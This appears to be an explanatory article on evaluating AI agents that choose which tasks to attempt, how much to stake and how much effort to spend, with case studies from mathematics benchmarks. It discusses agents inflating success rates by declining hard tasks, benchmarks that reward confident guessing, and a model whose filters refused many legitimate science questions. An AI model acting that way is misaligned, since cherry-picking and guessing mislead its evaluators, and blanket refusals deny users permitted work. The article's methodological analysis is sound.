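# Evaluating AI agents that choose their own tasks, bets and stakes

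## Why success rates mislead when the agent chooses

An AI agent is a program, usually a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. In the standard evaluation, every agent gets the same tasks, and a grader marks each task as solved or not. Agents are then ranked by success rate, the share of tasks they solved. This ranking is fair because the tasks are the same for every agent.

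Many agents now decline some tasks, pick others from a list, and decide how much money or computing time to commit. As a result, two equally able agents can have very different success rates, and a weaker agent can have a higher rate than a stronger one.

### Four kinds of choice

The simplest choice is whether to attempt a task. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" has declined a question, which researchers also call abstention. Customer-service agents similarly answer some conversations and leave the rest to human staff, although the business deploying the agent often makes part of that decision by writing rules that send certain topics to a person.

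An agent may also choose which task to take next. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Nobody assigned tasks. Each agent claimed one by writing a text file to a shared folder and removed the file when it finished, and a new session then claimed another. The agents mostly took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. In the simulated freelance market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), agents bid on up to five jobs a round, and clients weigh each bid against the agent's reputation for the relevant skill.

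A success rate also leaves out the stake, the amount an agent puts at risk on one bet or task. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models $10,000 each to trade on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. The models chose the size of their positions, up to 15% of the account in any one market. On Polymarket, the exchange where they could also search for their own markets, one model won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85% of its money over four weeks. Another won 10.5% and lost 0.09%. Those samples are small (the first model made 18 trades), but a model can win more often and still lose more money, because the profit from a win depends on the contract's price. A contract bought at 90 cents wins often but earns only 10 cents when it does, while one bought at 10 cents can lose most of the time and still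 break even.

The agent's remaining choice is how much effort to spend. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to reason before answering and at what length. Developers can set an effort level, which guides the amount of reasoning without guaranteeing it. Anthropic bills for that reasoning, so two runs that solve the same number of tasks can cost very different amounts.

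When an agent declines or picks tasks, it distorts its success rate by changing which tasks are counted. Its choices of stakes and effort change how much a success earns and how many resources it uses, and the success rate measures neither.

### Two success rates

Any measurement has to start from the task pool: the full set of tasks an agent could have attempted, which the evaluator fixes before the evaluation starts. Coverage is the share of the pool that the agent attempts. With those two terms in place, "success rate" splits in two:

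- success rate on attempts = successes ÷ tasks attempted
- success rate on the pool = successes ÷ all tasks in the pool, attempted or not

The success rate on the pool equals coverage multiplied by the success rate on attempts. Businesses already use this identity under other names. The dashboard for Fin, a customer-service agent, shows an "automation rate" (conversations resolved out of all conversations) as the product of an "involvement rate" and a "resolution rate". In mid-2026 Fin's makers stopped counting conversations in which the agent was active but never had an opportunity to answer. In their worked example, the agent was active in 750 of 1,000 conversations, could answer 500 and resolved 250. The new definition raises the resolution rate from 33% (250 out of 750) to 50% (250 out of 500). This definition is defensible, but the automation rate stays at 25% and a customer would notice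 no difference.

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same trade-off for decades as selective prediction, which *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces back to a 1957 paper by Chow. A selective model computes a confidence score for each answer and gives the answer only if the score clears a threshold. Researchers report coverage, the share of questions the model answers, together with "selective risk", the share of those answers that are wrong. Selective risk is one minus the success rate on attempts, so neither figure shows how often the model declined. A model that answers only one question, and gets it right, has a success rate on attempts of 100%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model that always declines has zero coverage and an undefined risk.

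The success rate on attempts is an average over only the tasks the agent chose. An agent can therefore raise its expected rate without getting better at any task, by dropping those it is less likely than average to solve. Suppose an agent expects k successes from n attempts and drops one task that it would have solved with probability p. Its expected rate becomes (k − p)/(n − 1), which is higher than k/n whenever p is below k/n.

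Changing which answers count can raise a success rate by a large amount, even when the answers themselves stay the same. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) ranked a model's answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by a confidence signal taken from a second model. On the 20% of questions where the signal was most favourable, the first model's accuracy was close to 100%.

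Still, telling likely successes from likely failures is often a useful ability, so there are two skills to measure. Execution skill is how often the agent succeeds on a given task once it attempts it. Selection skill is how well the agent chooses which tasks to attempt, given what it can do.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes an experiment that holds a model's ability nearly constant while its choices vary. Each model was offered nine programming contracts, one after another, that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The tasks were selected so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, so accepting every contract and declining every contract would both earn zero on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. GPT 4.1 kept accepting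 contracts at almost the same rate and earned roughly nothing. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that an agent can earn more purely by choosing its tasks better.

### Two agents and one hundred tasks

Suppose a pool has 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard tasks. Agent A attempts all of them, while Agent B attempts only the easy ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved (of 50) | 45 (90%) | 43 (86%) |
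| Medium tasks solved (of 30) | 15 (50%) | declined |
| Hard tasks solved (of 20) | 2 (10%) | declined |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Success rate on attempts | 62% | 86% |
| Success rate on the pool | 62% | 43% |

B leads by 24 points on attempts. Yet A is better on the easy tasks, the only ones both agents tried, and solves 19 more tasks in all. (In a real evaluation a gap of two tasks in fifty could easily be luck; here, take the rates as exact.)

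A could overtake B without improving at anything. If A declined the hard tasks, it would solve 60 of the 80 it attempted, or 75%. If it also declined the medium tasks, it would solve 45 of 50, or 90%, and rank first by success rate on attempted tasks, even though it would solve 17 fewer tasks than it does now.

Real models produce the same reversal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. o4-mini's success rate is slightly higher across all the questions, but gpt-5-thinking-mini's is far higher on the questions each model attempted, about 46% to 24%.

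A high success rate on self-chosen tasks can also hide how little an agent has learned. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which people and models chose one of six potions to brew on each turn and had to discover its recipe. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people when choosing their own potions, and both favoured the two-ingredient ones. Their scores dropped significantly on a surprise test that set every potion in turn, while the human average rose from 40% during free choice to 64% on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat people during free choice, but it scored almost perfectly on the test. An evaluator could not tell from the free-choice rates alone which of the three models had learned all the recipes.

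### Why neither rate settles which agent is better

An agent cannot raise its success rate on the pool by declining hard tasks. But this rate counts declined and failed tasks the same way, and for many purposes the difference matters. Of the 57 tasks that B did not solve, it failed 7 and declined 50.

B's 43% doesn't measure its ability either, because we don't know how it would have done on the 50 tasks it didn't attempt. If it had attempted all 100, it might have solved anywhere from 43 to 93, a range that includes A's 62.

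The gap widens when an agent declines tasks for reasons that have little to do with ability. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had safety filters that blocked many questions about biology and chemistry. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with an older model answering whatever Fable 5 refused. When refusals were counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter. The higher score is the combined result of two models. The lower score is a fair measure of what a user would get without the fallback, but a poor measure of Fable 5's ability in science.

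Scoring only the answered questions would not fix this. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the successor model answered 7 of 100 tasks on one drug-discovery benchmark. The model refused almost everything on pathogen biology but seldom refused routine work such as writing normalisation functions, so the remaining tasks are a different test from the one the evaluators wrote.

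Whether A or B is better depends partly on how heavily failures count. If they don't count at all, A wins by 62 successes to 43. If each failure subtracts as much as a success adds, A nets 24 and B nets 36, because A's 18 failures on hard tasks outweigh its two successes there. A would have netted 40 by attempting only the easy tasks, so it scores below B because of which tasks it chose rather than how well it carried them out.

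The value of each task also matters. If the penalty for failure stays the same but a hard task is worth ten easy ones, as might be the case for open research problems, A's two hard successes more than offset its failures on the hard tasks. Its total rises to 42, which puts it ahead of B again. The ranking has now changed twice, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

Published rankings shift in the same way. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%. On the test's main index, which penalises wrong answers, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.1 by 54 to 46.

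How much an agent's restraint matters depends on whether choosing tasks is part of its job. *MarketBench* (2026) models two agents, one more capable and more expensive, the other less capable and cheap. If each agent knows in advance which tasks it can do and bids accordingly, the cheap agent wins every task it can do, and the expensive one gets only the tasks the cheap one cannot do. An agent with modest execution skill is useful in such a market as long as it avoids work beyond its ability, so B might do very well there. A manager who assigns the tasks and needs all hundred done has much less use for B's restraint and should care about execution skill on the tasks as assigned.

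Most real uses lie between these cases, and an evaluation that rewards only completing tasks or only refusing them will tend to get only the behaviour it rewards. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) argues that neither the completion rate nor the refusal rate is enough alone, and tests agents on both feasible and impossible tasks. In its experiments, tuning the software around a model using only the impossible tasks could worsen performance on the feasible ones.

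### The order of decisions

An evaluator has several decisions to make, and the order matters because the later ones rest on the earlier ones.

1. Fix the task pool and the rule for what counts as an attempt, before any agent starts. Otherwise coverage has no denominator, and an agent's failures can turn into tasks it "never really tried".
2. Set the cost of a failure relative to declining, and announce it. An agent cannot choose sensibly without knowing the price of being wrong.
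3. Find out whether the agent knows which tasks it can do, separately from whether it can do them.
4. If the agent makes forecasts or places bets, pick a score that takes in the probabilities it states and the amounts it stakes, and run enough bets to tell skill from luck.
5. Charge for the effort the agent commits, including effort on tasks it fails or abandons.
6. Compare agents only after that, with an adjustment for difficulty if they attempted different tasks.
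7. Make the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it declined, to learn whether a high score came from picking easy ones. The evaluator has to reserve the budget for this at the start, even though the check itself comes last.

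## Fixing the task pool and counting every attempt

Research mathematics shows why an evaluator has to fix the task pool in advance and account for every task in it. AI systems have solved many open problems since 2025, but for most of that time the public heard about the successes without learning how many other problems the systems had tried.

### Solutions without a denominator

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which an internal version of its model Astra had found for less than $2,000 each. The blogger Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the ten successes came from 12 attempts or 1,000. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics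 Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying "we did try other major problems without success."

That month the mathematician Terence Tao made the general complaint. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, wrote that most of the evidence on AI's mathematical ability had not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, sort Tao's remarks into four shortcomings and add a fifth:

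- **Reporting bias.** Companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so the public has "a numerator without a denominator".
- **Costs.** Companies often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing power they used.
- **Human scaffolding.** Mathematicians may have steered the model with prompts that nobody published.
- **Contamination.** Part of the solution may already have been in the literature on which the model was trained.
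- **Comparison.** Nobody runs different models on the same problems, so the announcements can't show which model is better.

In September an advisory group of mathematicians recommended that any lab releasing many results at once say how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve (*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, 2026).

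OpenAI did include a denominator with its next release, a week later, saying in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing statistics on attempted problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems given to the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, treat each group as one problem, which gives a rate of about 9%. They estimate that 63% of these problems were fully solved and that special cases were solved in another 27%. Counting only full solutions, the rate is about 6%. Leech and colleagues call the result "insanely impressive", but note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The earlier rate may come from a different pool of problems, so readers can't tell from the percentages alone whether the model did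 worse or the problems were harder.

### What to settle before the first attempt

The remedy is mostly bookkeeping, but the evaluator has to do it before seeing the results, because afterward it is easy to adjust each of these choices to favor a particular conclusion.

1. List every task in the pool, with the rule that selected it, and put a dated copy where others can see it.
2. Define success: who or what checks an answer, and what happens if a task turns out to be badly worded.
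3. Fix the number of attempts per task, and the limit on money and time for each attempt.
4. Log every attempt, refusal and breakdown as it happens, including the prompt.
5. Report results for the whole pool, whatever else the report contains.

The fourth step needs a rule for cases that are neither a right answer nor a wrong one. The following is a workable default:

| What happened | How to count it |
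|---|---|
| The agent submits an answer and it passes the check | Success |
| The agent submits an answer and it fails the check | Failed attempt |
| The agent returns the task without an answer, with or without working on it | Declined; record any money spent |
| The agent runs out of time or money | Failed attempt |
| Something outside the agent breaks | Repeat under the same limits; if that is impossible, unsolved, with a note |
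| Graders cannot decide | Unsolved, with a note |

Every row stays in the denominator of the success rate on the pool. Whether an agent declined a task or ran out of budget affects only coverage and the success rate on attempts, but it can change both a lot. An agent that gives up after two days of work has chosen to stop, unlike one that reaches the budget limit.

Breakdowns are common enough that evaluations need a rule for counting them. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research problems for AI systems, ran four systems on ten problems in its second round. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes one of these systems, which produced nothing on one problem because the OpenAI service it depended on kept timing out. The system's developers counted that problem as unsolved in their analysis. Dropping it would have raised the system's score without the system solving any more problems.

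### A pool of 68 open problems

FrontierMath Erdős, which the research group Epoch AI released in September 2026, applies this procedure to mathematics. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems during the 20th century, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that listed 652 as unsolved. Bloom picked 68 for the benchmark. A problem qualified only if a human's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

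The agent must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program, Comparator, accepts the proof only if it proves exactly the statement in the benchmark and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Nobody knows whether an open conjecture is true, so the agent can succeed by either proving or disproving it, which keeps false conjectures in the pool as solvable tasks. Epoch's older benchmark of open problems asks instead for a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of those problems have no such solution, which would limit even a perfect agent to a score of 60–90%.

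Each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, no human guidance and no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%). The other four models solved none. They were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Epoch's protocol deals with four of the five shortcomings by reporting every failure, fixing and disclosing the budget, publishing the software around the model, and giving all models the same problems. The choice of problems deals with the fifth, contamination, because no proofs existed for a model to memorise.

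The budget rule also excluded one of Astra's successes from the score. OpenAI had not published prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch metered Astra at an older model's prices, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to between $545 and $572. Astra disproved problem 1, Erdős's 1931 conjecture on sets whose subsets all have different sums, at a cost of $405. Because this was over the limit, Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score, which it would have raised from 2.9% to 4.4%. They concede that the correction is imperfect. When Astra had really spent $300, its budget display showed about $140 still available, and with an accurate display it might have paced itself differently.

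The 3% is the rate for both solving a problem and writing the solution in Lean for $300, and writing it in Lean can be the larger job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about points in the plane that an OpenAI model had resolved earlier in the year. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the prose version could cite. An agent that finds the right argument but cannot formalise it counts as failing, so the benchmark may well understate mathematical ability.

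Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or AI systems as of October 29. OpenAI's October release accounts for many of them. The 17 come from anyone who tried, with any budget and any number of attempts, so the total should not be read as a score of 25%. The page separates the solutions into scored runs, Epoch's own extra attempts, and solutions from outside.

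Later models may train on the published solutions. Epoch's answer is to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. This is fair between models, but the remaining problems are harder. If all 17 solved problems were removed, Astra's original run would score 0 out of 51. Scores on the reduced pool therefore can't be compared with old scores on the full pool, and the evaluator has to recompute every model's result whenever the pool changes.

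### Aletheia and the 700 problems

In an earlier project, in December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site still marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened at each stage, which makes this one of the few such efforts with a complete count.

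Aletheia checks its own work, and it returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders found 12 of them too ambiguous to mark. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, which left 13 that correctly answered the problem he meant.

These counts give several success rates, and each answers a different question.

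| Calculation | Rate | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 63 of 200 | 31.5% | When Aletheia offers an answer that graders can mark, how often is the mathematics correct? |
| 13 of 200 | 6.5% | How often does such an answer also settle the problem Erdős meant? |
| 13 of 700 | 1.9% | What share of the pool did the run settle, at least in part, by any means? |
| 5 of 700 | 0.7% | What share did it settle, at least in part, with something apparently new? |
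| 2 of 700 | 0.3% | What share did it settle completely with something apparently new? |

A mathematician deciding whether to read Aletheia's output needs the 6.5%, which implies checking about 15 answers for each useful one. Someone asking how many open Erdős problems the agent could clear should look at the bottom three rows. The 31.5% is a fair measure of logical correctness and a poor guide to anything a mathematician would want. (Counting the 12 ambiguous answers as unsolved, as in the default rule above, lowers it to 29.7% and the 6.5% to 6.1%.)

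The paper's abstract credits Aletheia with five "seemingly novel autonomous solutions" and attributes the other eight to previous solutions in the literature. According to the paper's table, Aletheia fully solved two of the five problems and solved only one part of each of the other three, which have several parts. One of the two full solutions follows immediately from known results, and the team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. Among the other eight, Aletheia found an existing published solution in five cases, and in three it worked out an answer that human checkers later found in print.

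The count also fell during checking, from nine apparently new solutions at one stage to five, because of literature searches rather than errors in the mathematics. An evaluator who stopped after verifying the proofs would have reported almost twice as many discoveries. If an evaluation is meant to measure newness, its definition of success has to include newness from the start, and evaluators need to set aside time to check it.

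The evaluators were responsible for some of the 50 misread problems. They had not given Aletheia the definitions used on Bloom's site, and several problem statements were wrong, either on the site or in Erdős's own papers. Formal proof does not remove this risk, because a computer checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may not match what Erdős meant. Someone who understands the tasks should read every statement before the run, as Bloom did for the 18 statements in FrontierMath Erdős that an AI system had translated into Lean.

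### The best of several attempts

Retries can raise a success rate as much as dropping tasks can. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 20% chance per attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Researchers often report this figure as "pass@k", which is fine as long as the reader knows k.

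First Proof's opening round, in February 2026, is a small example. The organisers published ten problems from their own research whose solutions had never appeared in print or online, and released the answers a week later. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes that round as an informal experiment without enforced rules or official grading. Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia, and both offered solutions to the same six problems and none for the other four.

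| | Success rate on attempts | Success rate on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| The other version | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| The better answer on each problem | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The bottom row is the combined score of two versions of the agent, with a perfect judge choosing between their solutions. On three of the six problems, one version was right and the other wrong. A user who chose between them by coin toss would therefore expect 4.5 correct solutions, fewer than from the better version alone.

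Judging the proofs was also hard. Problem 7 was one of the three, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used its two proofs to test an AI checker. The invalid proof contained a "highly concealed" error. Before giving that proof to the checker, the researchers shortened it and stated an assumption explicitly so that the checker would not focus on the wrong flaw. When checking is that difficult, the best-of-two figure overstates what a user would get.

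In FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, the agent can try as many arguments as it likes within one attempt, and Lean automatically checks which ones work. The user would actually receive the successful proof, so the only question is how much all the tries cost.

Epoch also made extra attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and published them separately from the score. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, or 7%. It solved one problem in six of six attempts, another in four of four, problem 1 in two of four, and two others in one of three each. These success rates add up to about three, which is how many problems Astra would solve on average with one attempt at each. Part of the rise from two to five therefore came from making several attempts per problem. On 56 other problems, 172 completed attempts produced no solutions.

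Retries therefore help on tasks an agent sometimes solves and are wasted on the rest. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes one value of p for all tasks. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, for the scored run.

Taking the best result across different systems has the same effect. In First Proof's second round, at least one of the four systems produced a passing solution to seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this is not a 70% score for any one system. ProofCouncil passed six. In the third round, in October 2026, ProofCouncil passed nine and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The problems and the marking scheme had both changed, so either change may explain part of ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine.

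Trying a different prompt also counts as another attempt. *First Proof* (2026) prints in full the two prompts its organisers used when they tested the opening round's questions on two commercial models. If an evaluator tries several prompts and reports the best result, the log should show that it was the best of several attempts. The safest headline figure is the average over single attempts. Any best-of-k figure should appear beside it, labelled with k and with who chose the best attempt.

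### Whoever picks the pool also selects

A fixed pool stops the agent, and the company behind it, from choosing the denominator after the fact. The evaluator chooses it instead, and three results on Erdős problems show how much that choice matters. Aletheia settled 1.9% of its pool. A Google agent that searched for formal proofs resolved 9 of the 353 statements that volunteers had translated into Lean, or 2.5%, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Astra solved 2.9% of Bloom's 68 problems. The rates are similar, but Aletheia's successes came largely from problems that were open because few people had looked at them, while mathematicians had worked on most of Bloom's 68 for decades.

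Bloom calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and admits a bias towards favourite topics. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one idea about them might solve several tasks. The 68 tasks cover only 65 numbered problems, because one problem appears as three conjectures and another as two.

The date of selection also matters. Bloom could choose only problems that were still open in August 2026. By then, AI systems had solved a handful of famous ones, including three that the internal version of Astra had settled, as OpenAI announced on August 1. Those three could not enter the pool, so Astra lost some of the problems on which it was strongest, while the Claude models lost none of theirs through that announcement. The effect on the scores is probably small, but limiting a pool to problems that earlier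 systems left unsolved will always put the systems that solved the others at a disadvantage.

No procedure removes the evaluator's judgment, but it helps if someone with no stake in the result picks the pool and if the longer list the tasks came from is published. Running a random sample from that list alongside the curated pool would also show how much the curation changed the score. For Bloom's site, the sample would be 68 problems drawn at random from the 652.

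FrontierMath Erdős requires every model to attempt every problem, so by design its score measures execution skill under a budget but not selection skill. Measuring both requires a pool that is also fixed, an agent that is free to decline tasks, and a penalty for the tasks it gets wrong.

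## Scoring attempts when the agent may decline

If an agent may decline tasks, the evaluator has to give it a reason to decline the right ones. Subtracting points for failures does this. Suppose a success earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a failure costs L points. An agent with probability p of solving a task can then expect to score

p − L(1 − p)

by attempting it. Attempting pays when this is above zero, which happens when p exceeds L/(1 + L).

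The evaluator can also set the penalty by first deciding how sure an agent should be before it attempts a task. For a confidence target t, the penalty is L = t/(1 − t). A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. The penalty is worth checking before it is announced. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (OpenAI, 2025), which proposed stating confidence targets in the questions, gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but with that penalty an agent should attempt any task it has more than a 67% chance of solving.

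Researchers write this rule on several scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* multiplies every score by 1 − t, so at a target of 85% a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for a mistake, because they find that version easier to understand. All three versions rank agents the same way at any one target, but their rankings can differ when an evaluator averages over several targets. On the original scale, a mistake loses 9 points at the 90% target and 1 point at the 50% target, so the 90% run dominates the average. Multiplying by 1 − t reduces these penalties to 0.9 and 0.5, so that scale is usually the better choice for an average.

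The rule comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed pattern-recognition systems that could refuse to classify an input. Chow assigned a loss of 1 to an error and a smaller loss, c, to a rejection. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, the best policy is to reject whenever the most likely class has a probability of 1 − c or less. Setting c to 0.2 is therefore the same as setting a confidence target of 80%, or a penalty of 4. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that to follow the rule, the system only has to determine whether the probability is above 80%, not its exact value.

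Chow's rule for when to decline assumes that the system knows the true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that later researchers found the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. A penalty gives an agent a reason to be selective, but the agent still has to estimate its chances of success, which can be hard.

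### Penalised scores for agents A and B

Suppose each success earns one point and each failure loses L points. Agent A, with 62 successes and 38 failures, scores 62 − 38L. Agent B, with 43 successes and 7 failures, scores 43 − 7L. B scores higher than A when L exceeds 19/31, or about 0.61.

That penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 38%, which is also the success rate on A's extra attempts, since A makes 50 more attempts than B and gets 19 more successes. An evaluator should prefer A if that rate is acceptable for extra attempts, and B if they want a higher one.

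The table also shows what A would have scored if it had been more selective.

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attempting everything | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| A, easy and medium tasks only | 60 | 40 | 0 | −120 |
| A, easy tasks only | 45 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| B, easy tasks only | 43 | 36 | 22 | −20 |

A loses more points by choosing tasks poorly at L = 3 than at L = 1. At L = 3, it finishes 74 points behind B, but it would have finished 8 points ahead if it had attempted the same tasks as B. At L = 9, B chooses badly too. Its 86% success rate on easy tasks is below the 90% target, so it would have done better to decline everything.

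This criticism is fair only if the agents knew the penalty. If the instructions only asked A to solve as many tasks as possible, it was right to attempt all 100, and applying a penalty of 3 afterward does not measure its judgment.

### Risk-coverage curves

A penalised score describes an agent at one level of caution. A risk-coverage curve shows all of them, by plotting the error rate on attempted tasks (the risk) against coverage. To build one:

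1. Make the agent attempt every task in the pool and state a confidence for each. If the question is how well it chooses tasks, it should state the confidence before it starts work.
2. Sort the tasks from the highest confidence to the lowest.
3. For each k from 1 to the size of the pool, calculate the error rate on the top k tasks. Add tasks with equal confidence together, because their order is arbitrary.
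4. Plot each error rate against coverage, which is k divided by the size of the pool.

Suppose A ranks easy tasks above medium ones and medium above hard, but can't tell tasks of the same difficulty apart. Its expected error rate is then 10% at 50% coverage, 25% at 80% coverage and 38% at full coverage. We have only one point for B, a 14% error rate at 50% coverage. A is therefore the better agent when both attempt half the tasks, which can't be seen from the scores of −52 and 22.

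The penalised scores can also be calculated from the curve. At coverage c and error rate r, the average score per task in the pool is c × (1 − r(1 + L)). This is positive only when the error rate is below 1 − t, so with a target of 75%, an agent must fail fewer than one in four attempts to average above zero.

The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For A it is about 17%. If A's confidences were random, the curve would be flat at 38%, and the area would also be 38%. If A ranked all 62 of its successes above all 38 failures, the area would be about 8%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected, so the area under their curve is one minus this area.

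An agent can have a small area without knowing its limits. One that fails 10% of the pool and assigns its confidences at random has an area of 10%, which is lower than A's 17%. The evaluator should therefore report the error rate at full coverage beside the area, because the gap between them shows how much the ranking helps.

Two agents can also have similar curves but differ in how much of the curve they can reach. He, He and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a 30-billion-parameter model in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. One version read a confidence target in the prompt and decided whether to answer. The other stated a confidence with each answer, and the researchers discarded answers below the target. Their curves were close, but the first version could reach lower coverage and so lower error rates. The second stated its confidence only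 in steps of a tenth, which left few possible thresholds. A comparison at a single level of coverage would have missed this difference, which matters to anyone who needs a very low error rate.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks set L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero. A correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so an agent should attempt every task it has any chance of getting right.

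Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argued in the 2025 OpenAI paper that this helps explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. Developers use benchmark scores to tune models and to choose between them. A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know, so developers select for guessing. They checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

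"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposed stating a confidence target and the penalty for wrong answers in each question. Several school and university exams, including India's JEE and the AMC mathematics contests, have similarly penalised wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. The paper recommended changing established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test has little effect while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

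In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change which systems an evaluation favours. They gave four then-frontier models a safeguard that made each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When each question included the scoring rule for a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

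Scoring with a penalty showed much of the safeguard's benefit even when the questions didn't mention the penalty. GPT-5 scored 0.05 without the safeguard and 0.28 with it on the original questions, with a penalty of 1. Stating the penalty rule in the questions helped mainly when GPT-5 had no safeguard, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.18.

Stating the scoring rule is useful even when there is no penalty for wrong answers. The same paper reran the comparison between GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, and with no scoring rule in the question, o4-mini again led on accuracy, by 20.6% to 16.0%. With an instruction never to decline, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini had led only because it guessed more often.

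### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

The clearest current example is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L is 1 and the confidence target is 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48, between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1.

The published figures are enough to work out how Carbon and Fable 5.1 answered, and how the same answers would score under other penalties.

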